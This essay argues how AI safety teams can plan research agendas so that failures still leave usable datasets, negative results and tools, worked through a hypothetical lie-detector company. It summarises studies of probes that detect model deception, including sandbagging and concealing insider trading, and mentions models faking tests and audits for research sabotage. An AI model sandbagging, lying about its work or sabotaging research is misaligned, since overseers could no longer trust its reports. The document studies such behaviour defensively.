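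Google DeepMind excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave. It thinks these are so artificial that a team can easily spend its time on quirks that will not appear in leading models. Good projects of this kind exist, but it expects them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. This warning applies directly to the lie-detector company, which can get lies most easily from a model it has told to lie. Google DeepMind suggests looking for lies that arise naturally, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests. It also thinks a team could reasonably postpone work on lie detection until better natural examples exist.

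Time limits keep the exploration from drifting. The team sets the length in advance, and Google DeepMind aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days, the researchers ask what they have found. At the end, they must use their insight to do or predict something they can check, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find such a test, they may have one extension of fixed length.

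Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, supervised by researchers at Google DeepMind, worked in roughly this way. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The biggest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model corrected itself. They guessed that the ordinary model could already do this but didn't do so at the right times. To check, they had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should correct itself. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

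Lindsey's team at Anthropic is a counterexample. Its members spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character is, with no clear test in mind, before they found a direction in the activations that corresponds to it. Google DeepMind thinks the team can work this way because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. That may be right, but the evidence on both sides consists of successes picked by people close to the work. Nobody has compared teams that had a two-week limit with similar teams without one.

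### Users and hosts

In the historical cases, outside demand best explained which byproducts people went on to use. A team can look for that demand before it builds anything by finding a particular person who wants the output and asking what form it should take. "The safety community" doesn't count as a user here, because a team can't put that question to a whole community.

In the companion post, Google DeepMind similarly suggests judging some interpretability work by whether people outside the field use it. It adds that adoption is weak evidence of the work's value if the user just thinks interpretability is exciting. A better sign is that the user has compared the tool with a simple alternative and kept it.

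An output is also more likely to last if other researchers can use it right away. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for researchers developing methods to analyse models' written reasoning. Each task has an objective answer, and a monitor based on GPT-5.2 does poorly on unfamiliar data in all nine. They included results for several simple methods, so other teams can see whether their own methods do better.

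Anthropic's Petri shows how a tool can move to an outside host. Anthropic built it to let researchers test a guess about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of work. One AI, the auditor, holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic released the code in October 2025, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to make the tests realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

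In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Anthropic said people across the industry would see the results as neutral if no AI laboratory controlled the tool. By then Petri had a serious outside user, and Meridian was already responsible for related tools. The third version, released with the handover, separates the auditor from the model under test, so users can change one without rewriting the other.

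Petri was successful, and Anthropic had used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic has reasons to want the tool to last. A small company with a failed agenda would have much less to offer a host. It is also too early to know how well Meridian Labs will maintain Petri. But the lie-detector company could follow the same order as Petri and find a user before a host, while it still has staff to answer questions.

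All of this takes money, which a team tends to run out of when it needs to release its work. If, without a reserve, the company had a 50% chance of never finishing its dataset after a failure, the dataset's average share would fall from 0.43 to 0.21. Only the last column of the table covers running out of money, but the dataset could go unfinished in any column, because staff can lose interest after any failure, as De Clercq did with suramin.

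Furman and Stern's study of cell collections is still the best evidence that hosting matters. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of 105 studies, found only five randomised experiments and two studies of open data and materials. A team therefore can't look up how much of its budget to reserve for a release, but it can ask the intended user what a usable release would contain, estimate the work, and set that amount aside before spending on anything else.

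### Negative results that others can use

The most likely failure in the example is that the hypothesis is false, so the company should plan for a negative result as carefully as it plans its dataset. Many negative results are never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from one set of US-funded experiments. It also cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

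Publishing every failure would not help much. Lee distinguishes a flawed experiment, a sound experiment with a negative result, and an ambiguous case where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Steinhardt is stricter and sees little value in a negative result that doesn't explain the failure, because a team that tries an idea once may have tested only a thousandth of its possible versions.

Yoo and Skapars come close to meeting that standard. They trained a probe on role-played deception by a small Llama model and tried it on three other kinds. The scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were:

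| Kind of deception | Score |
|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when someone asks about it | 0.874 |
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging) | 0.606 |

These results alone could not show whether the activations lacked a usable signal or the original probe had missed it. Probes trained directly on each kind of deception, within the same reduced set of directions, scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the signal was there and the original probe had learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model pick out directions that seemed to represent something general, which closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable score for the insider-trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. They also list what they left untested, including other models, non-linear probes, and whether the directions cause deception.

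A record that another team can use should therefore contain:

- the prediction, and what would have counted as success, written before the experiment
- the exact model, prompts, data and code
- how many set-ups the team tried, including those it abandoned
- a check that the method could have worked, such as a probe trained on the target data
- the best simple alternative, tested with equal care
- the smallest effect the experiment could have detected
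- the likely cause of the failure, and the versions nobody tried.

Researchers can easily leave out the number of set-ups they tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask for this number and ask that prompts and models be specified in advance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) shows why this matters for deception. The choice of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. A team that tried one prompt and failed may therefore have learned only that the prompt was bad.

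Psychology has the best evidence on how to get negative results published. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the planned method before anyone collects data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it.

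In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers who doubt a hypothesis have more reason to want the guaranteed publication that a registered report offers. Other comparisons, which mix registered reports with studies whose authors simply filed a plan in advance, find smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites figures of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. In parapsychology, where most scientists doubt that there is anything to find, *Study preregistration* reports 16% against 46.6%.

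The extra discipline doesn't seem to make the work duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports much higher than comparable ordinary papers for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

These studies show that more negative results appear when publication doesn't depend on the outcome, but not that anyone then uses those results. Lee argues that language models will make old failures much easier to find. This is plausible, but Lee has only proposed experiments to test the benefits, not run them.

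AI researchers have few places to submit a registered report. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI venues do not require researchers to register their experiments. It also reports that researchers who register elsewhere experience more stress and longer projects but still recommend the practice. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop reviewed plans before results existed. A team can also register its own plan, but it needs someone else to enforce it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a paper with a negative result, reports that the project wrote a program to enforce its registered plan but found no evidence that the program ever ran.

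Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Ending publication bias* that funders ask for a one-page summary of null results. A summary suits a failing agenda better than a full paper because the staff may already be looking for other jobs. It can link to the data and code.

### Redesigning the dataset

The original dataset has one label per conversation, for whether the model lied. The company could also label the kind of deception, include lies that arose naturally, publish the scripts that produced the conversations so that others can rerun them on new models, and keep part of the data private to test other people's detectors.

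| Dataset | Hypothesis false (45%) | Others got there first (25%) | Too late (15%) | Nobody uses it (10%) | Money ends (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Redesigned | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The higher figure for a false hypothesis has some support. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* finds that the best single probe improves on its baseline by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improves on it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, though tests on artificial data suggest that a team could get close to it by choosing in advance. If a universal detector is impossible, the next team will probably want labels that identify the kind of deception. The other figures are based only on reasoning. A private test would be useful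 for checking detectors written by AI agents, and transcripts go out of date faster than scripts when new models appear.

The redesign raises the share that survives by 0.20. It adds between 0.1 and 0.3 under each of the five kinds of failure, so the gain stays in that range however the team weights them. People who disagree about why the agenda might fail can therefore still agree on the change.

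The redesign also takes time. If the extra labels take two minutes per conversation, 20,000 conversations need about 670 more hours, or roughly 2% of what eight people work in two years. In Cotton-Barratt's model, where a team with a 10% chance of success loses about 0.7 percentage points by diverting a tenth of its effort, this would lower the agenda's chance of success by less than 0.2 points. If the dataset at full value would raise other teams' chance of solving the problem by 3 points, the redesign adds 0.6 points to their chance whenever the agenda fails. With the other teams' chance at 20%, that gain would justify lowering the agenda's own chance by as much as 0.7 points under the earlier break-even condition. The company should redesign the dataset unless its estimate of the dataset's value is several times too high.

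### A stopping rule for the agenda

The company's rule could read as follows:

1. By 30 June 2027, one probe must score at least 0.80 on each of three kinds of deception that were not in its training data, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers of each kind.
2. On at least two of the three, the probe must also beat the best available monitor that reads only the text.
3. A researcher at another organisation, who gains nothing if the agenda continues, holds the test data and runs the test once.
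4. If the probe fails, the second stage does not start. The team has eight weeks and a reserved sum to release the dataset, the code and a record of the negative result.
5. The outside researcher may allow one extension of four weeks, but only to repair a fault in the test, not to try a new method.
6. If anyone else releases a detector that passes the same test, the agenda ends at once and the team moves to the release.

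The threshold has to allow for chance. If it were 0.85, a probe whose true score was exactly 0.85 would pass each part about half the time and all three about one time in eight. With a threshold of 0.80 and samples of this size, that probe would meet the first condition about 98% of the time, while a probe with a true score of 0.75 would pass any single part about 2% of the time. The test is also hard to pass by current standards, since the probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-play would have passed one part out of three.

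The first two conditions test the hypothesis, and the last deals with progress elsewhere. None shows whether developers would run the detector. The company could add a condition that, by the same date, a named developer or outside tester agrees to try the detector on real conversations.

The rule could still end worthwhile work. A probe that catches both forms of insider-trading deception but misses sandbagging would fail, though some monitoring teams might want it. The company could then propose a set of specialised probes, but that project would rest on different assumptions and should compete for funding like any other new proposal.

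## When is it better to put everything into the main bet?

Time that the lie-detector company spends on a better dataset, an outside test and a careful release is time it could spend on its detector. There are four main arguments for putting that time into the detector. Planning for failure may make researchers less ambitious. A few enormous successes may be worth more than the byproducts of all the failures. A funder who wants byproducts may be able to pay for them separately. Some byproducts also do harm.

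### Hedging and ambition

Richard Ngo's objection to Google DeepMind's change of course applies to much of the advice on designing an agenda. Ngo argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important discoveries, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest of them will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. If Ngo is right, a team that has to name a user for each output will tend to choose outputs that somebody already wants over something like a new theory of intelligence, which has no users yet.

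Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could recognise as successful before they had to rely on it. He thinks much of the field instead does engineering or collects evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He worries that newcomers will give up on fundamental progress before they understand what they would lose.

John Wentworth made a related complaint in a December 2024 essay on the state of alignment research. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, researchers avoid the core of the problem because they see no way to make progress on it, and instead choose easier problems that may not matter. Asking for a list of likely byproducts could make this worse, since easier problems usually offer more of them.

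Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should generally favour it. He said that work such as chain-of-thought monitoring and methods for controlling untrusted AI could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one would be sure of this beforehand. Google DeepMind's researchers had already conceded in their post that undirected science might produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to do it. But they expect too many people to choose it anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also point out that a team can limit each approach to two weeks and keep working on the same hard problem.

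Neither side's evidence is strong. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and few people remember those who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. MIRI's 2017 project was very ambitious, and it left very little behind. On the other hand, although most progress is incremental, alignment may be one of the problems that only a breakthrough can solve. The disagreement depends mainly on whether many partial safeguards can add up to enough protection. Shah gives any part of the field at least a 10% chance of making things worse but expects the work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially, while Ngo is unsure whether most of it helps at all.

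Pursuing an ambitious goal conflicts less with producing useful byproducts than Ngo's examples suggest. Darwin spent eight years classifying barnacles before he published his theory of evolution, and specialists were still using the resulting books more than a century later. His work might have suffered if he had needed to justify each step by its likely users, but not if he had only needed to label his specimens. The study of the Howard Hughes scientists also supports giving some researchers the freedom to change direction. So Ngo's argument is a good reason to let some teams start without naming any users, but not to let them leave their data in a mess.

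Yogesh concludes that an interpretability project should commit either to understanding a model or to improving a score. A funder could still hedge by asking some teams for understanding and others for better scores, with each team committing fully to its own goal.

### Rare, enormous successes

Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known case for betting on rare successes. Karnofsky compared two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other would have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieve nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so he was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough.

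He suspected that much of the best philanthropy is like the second grant. For example, Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which is widely credited with saving more than a billion people from starvation. One success on that scale could make up for a great many failures.

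Karnofsky therefore rejected any rule that would screen out the biggest successes, such as requiring strong evidence or agreement among experts. Requiring useful byproducts could screen them out too. Suppose a funder can support only one of two agendas. The first has a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives and leaves nothing if it fails, so it saves 500 lives on average. The second has a 5% chance of saving 5,000 lives and leaves byproducts that save 100 if it fails, so it saves 345 on average. A funder who insists on byproducts would choose the second and save 155 fewer lives on average.

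Karnofsky's reasoning isn't a reason to avoid byproducts that take nothing away from the main bet. If the first agenda could also leave a dataset that would save 50 lives after a failure, the average number of lives it saves would rise from 500 to 545. But if making it lowered the chance of success from 10% to 9%, the average would fall to 495.5, and the team should not make the dataset. This is the same comparison as in the break-even condition, with lives as the unit.

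Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, now describes its practice a little more cautiously. Its *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the comparison of the two grants but adds that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. The funder considers this a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants in some cases, and it looks for projects where even partial success could be highly valuable. Its chair, Cari Tuna, says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that it has no "inherent bias towards high-risk giving". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but has since found good ones in between. Karnofsky had also denied any basic preference for risk, so the change is more in emphasis than in principle.

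Someone who thinks researchers exaggerate their chances of success should give byproducts more weight. If the first agenda's real chance of success is 2% instead of 10%, its main bet saves 100 lives on average, not 500. The dataset adds 49 lives instead of 45, because the agenda fails more often, and its share of the total rises from 8% to 33%.

It is also unclear how often hits occur. Karnofsky's examples show that hits happen, but he chose them because they succeeded, just as historians choose famous byproducts. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* (Wildeford, 2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for someone to do it.

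Some of Coefficient Giving's successes are things that an AI safety agenda would count as byproducts. The funder includes David Baker's protein-design laboratory among its hits, partly for software such as RFdiffusion that other scientists now use. Berger cites the early funding of what became MATS as an example of how valuable it can be to build up a field. By contrast, the funder says that its grants for gene drives, which could spread anti-malaria traits through mosquito populations, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and it lists them among the bets that have not yet delivered. It apparently gives little credit for scientific progress that has not reached anyone, but it will fund tools and training when those are its goal.

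### Paying for byproducts directly

A government that wants better medical devices should pay for research on medical devices. That is the obvious reply to supporters of space exploration, who for decades have often pointed to NASA's spinoffs, the useful technologies that come out of its work on spacecraft.

The best-known estimate of NASA's wider benefits comes from Evans (1976), *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, a Chase Econometrics study done under contract with NASA. Evans first calculated how much of the growth in US economic capacity could not be explained by more workers or equipment. He then estimated how closely this remainder followed NASA's research spending, other research spending, the mix of industries and how fully the economy was using its capacity. He concluded that NASA's research had earned a return of 43% a year, and that if NASA spent an extra $1 billion every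 year from 1975, national output would be $23 billion higher by 1984.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, disagreed in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), which found the study useful as exploratory research but not convincing proof that the benefits were so large. Hertzfeld's review from the mid-1980s, *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, explains some of the problems. Chase had only 15 years of data and tried about 60 versions of its equation before choosing the one that looked best. That version implies that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research, which should have made people suspicious. In 1980 Chase repeated the work for NASA with better data covering more years, and the effect was no longer statistically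 different from zero.

Hertzfeld stresses that the second result does not show that NASA's research had no benefit. The research made up about 0.25% of national output, which is less than the error in measuring output itself. Other studies used different methods and had different problems:

| Study | Estimated benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest Research Institute, 1971 | $7 for each $1 NASA spent | Assumed that NASA's research was as productive as all other American research |
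| Mathematica, 1975 | $7 billion over ten years from four technologies | Chose successful technologies and left out the costs |
| Mathtech, 1977 | $3 to $340 for each $1, for nine inventions | Chose successes and counted only the cost of adapting them for other uses |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | No consistent effect | Covered a short period in which other economic changes could hide an effect |
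| Study for the European Space Agency, 1978 | 2.7 times the value of its contracts | Relied on what the contractors said |

Even a reliable estimate of a large return would not settle whether to fund spinoffs directly, because the same money might have produced more if the government had spent it on the spinoffs themselves. GAO has also said that the government needs criteria for deciding when to pay directly for research meant to produce commercial innovations. One criterion for a research agenda is a simple comparison of costs.

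Suppose an agenda costs 6. Its main bet is worth 5 on average and its byproducts are worth 3, so funding it gains 2. If another team could make the same byproducts for 0.5, the funder should pay only for those and gain 2.5. If making them separately would cost 2, buying them alone would gain only 1, so the agenda is the better choice. When the main bet is worth less than the agenda costs, byproducts can justify the agenda only if buying them separately would cost more than the shortfall, which is 1 in this example.

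A serious objection to funding a whole agenda for its labelled data or trained people is that a funder can pay for these directly. It can hire experts to label conversations, and Coefficient Giving has paid for MATS to train researchers without first choosing an agenda for all of them to join.

The best reply is that some byproducts need a hard goal. Mathematica estimated how much sooner four technologies, including integrated circuits, came into use because NASA's requirements were so demanding. It did not credit NASA with inventing them. The European study found that strict standards for space equipment helped contractors win other customers. The largest share of the benefits, about 35%, came from a more skilled workforce, and about two-thirds of the benefits appeared in the contractors' other work. A government could not easily have ordered those improvements one by one. But a demanding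 project in medicine or energy might have had similar effects, so this is an argument for hard goals in general, not for space exploration in particular.

In AI safety, concepts and negative results are the hardest byproducts to buy separately. A funder can't find out that detectors miss complicated lies without paying for a serious attempt to build a good detector. Even a dataset may depend on such an attempt. Before anyone had seen a detector fail on a new kind of deception, a funder ordering a set of conversations would probably have asked only for a label on each showing whether the model lied. The better design, which labels the kind of deception, came from studying those failures. A funder should therefore buy tools, labels and training directly when it already knows what it wants, and credit agendas mainly for what people can learn only by trying to reach the goal.

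### Byproducts that do harm

A tool that helps safety researchers may also help developers build more powerful AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented in 2017, partly as research on safety. They wanted a way to give an AI a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short video clips of the AI's behaviour and chose the better clip. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the AI learned to behave in ways this network scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

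OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

Christiano defended RLHF research in a 2023 essay, arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can work productively on harder alignment problems. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. In his view, holding it back might have slowed progress for a while, but the improvements would then have come more suddenly. Ngo says he is confused about whether RLHF has been good, bad or neutral overall.

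Christiano helped invent RLHF, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about imitation is important. Nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, but if companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots helpful, it did less harm than its success suggests. It also did less good, unless it made models safer in ways that imitation would not have.

RLHF is also an imperfect example of a harmful byproduct, because it was the main product of research that worked. A team that put everything into the same goal would have produced it too. The case is a warning about all useful safety research and doesn't particularly favor the main bet.

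Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a way to look for this kind of harm in 2022. For each safety problem, they ask how much general progress in AI would help solve it, and how much progress on it would advance AI in general. They prefer research that makes models safer without making them more capable, so they favour work on honesty over work on truthfulness. Truthfulness requires more factual knowledge, which makes a model more capable, whereas honesty only requires its statements to match its beliefs.

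Researchers can partly check by measurement whether a method improves safety in particular or only makes the model more capable. Suppose a new training method raises the share of honest answers from 60% to 80% and leaves the model's score on a general knowledge test at 70%. That method improves safety in particular. Suppose another method also raises honesty to 80%, but raises the knowledge score to 85%. If ordinary models that score 85% already give honest answers 80% of the time, the second method has improved honesty only by making the model more capable.

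RLHF shows why a narrow version of this test is not enough. OpenAI's first instruction-following models did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, so RLHF might have passed even though it made the models far more useful to customers. Hendrycks and Woodside would still have rejected it, on the grounds that learning people's preferences about tasks has "obvious externalities" because "humans prefer smarter models". Christiano thinks avoiding all safety work that also makes models more capable would be a mistake, because the field would give up realistic methods for short delays.

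The lie-detector company would have to consider both uses of its work. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that lie detection could reveal knowledge that a model has but does not use, and developers might then find ways to draw it out. The company's software for recording activations is even easier to reuse, because it helps with almost any question about a model, including why the model is bad at mathematics. Labels for different kinds of deception have fewer uses outside safety. The outputs most likely to stay useful if the main hypothesis fails can therefore also be the most open to misuse, and a team that chooses byproducts only by how many people could use them will tend to choose those.

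The harm can also occur when the agenda succeeds and the byproducts were not needed. Suppose the software would raise other teams' chance of solving the problem by 2 percentage points if the company fails, but publishing it would speed up AI progress and so lower the overall chance of a solution by 0.5 points. If the company has a 10% chance of success, publishing raises the overall chance by 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 points. If it has an 80% chance, publishing changes the overall chance by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 points. The company could avoid some of this harm by releasing the software only after a failure, or only to safety teams. Secrecy on MIRI's scale would leave outsiders with almost nothing to use, so it is better to choose byproducts with few uses outside safety and publish those.

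### Conditions that favour full commitment

Under the break-even condition, a team with a high chance of success has the least reason to plan for failure. But someone outside the team should also estimate that chance. People devoted to a project are poor judges of when to end it, as Adner and Levinthal observed, and they are probably no better at judging its chance of success.

Full commitment can also be right for a long shot if the work needs some minimum budget, as with a large experiment that is useless unless the team completes it. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of success with its whole budget and only 5% with nine-tenths of it. If others have a 20% chance of solving the problem after the team fails, the byproducts from the remaining tenth would need to raise that chance to about 41% to make up the difference, which very few datasets could do. A funder should then pay for the whole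 experiment or none of it. Many teams will claim to need such a minimum, so the funder should ask what would fail with a smaller budget and whether a cheap first stage could test the idea.

Coefficient Giving now writes that transformative AI may arrive soon, which would leave other teams little time to find and use a byproduct. This favours the main bet only if the main bet will be ready sooner. A deadline too short for the byproducts to be useful is no reason to concentrate on a theory that needs fifteen years. The case for byproducts is weakest when AI agents or another laboratory will soon produce them anyway.

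Full commitment is also easier to justify for one team than for a whole field. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that the funder divides its money among several broad approaches, but thinks smaller donors, or people with a strong conviction, can sensibly concentrate on one area. An eight-person team is in a similar position to a small donor. It can put everything into one hypothesis if other teams are working on alternatives that rest on different assumptions.

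The lie-detector company should still redesign the dataset, because the better labels take little extra work. But it should write only as much software as its own experiments need, because a general tool is easy to replace and is the output most likely to help developers build more capable AI. If the final test needs all the time left before the money runs out, the company should finish the test first and release the labels it already has.
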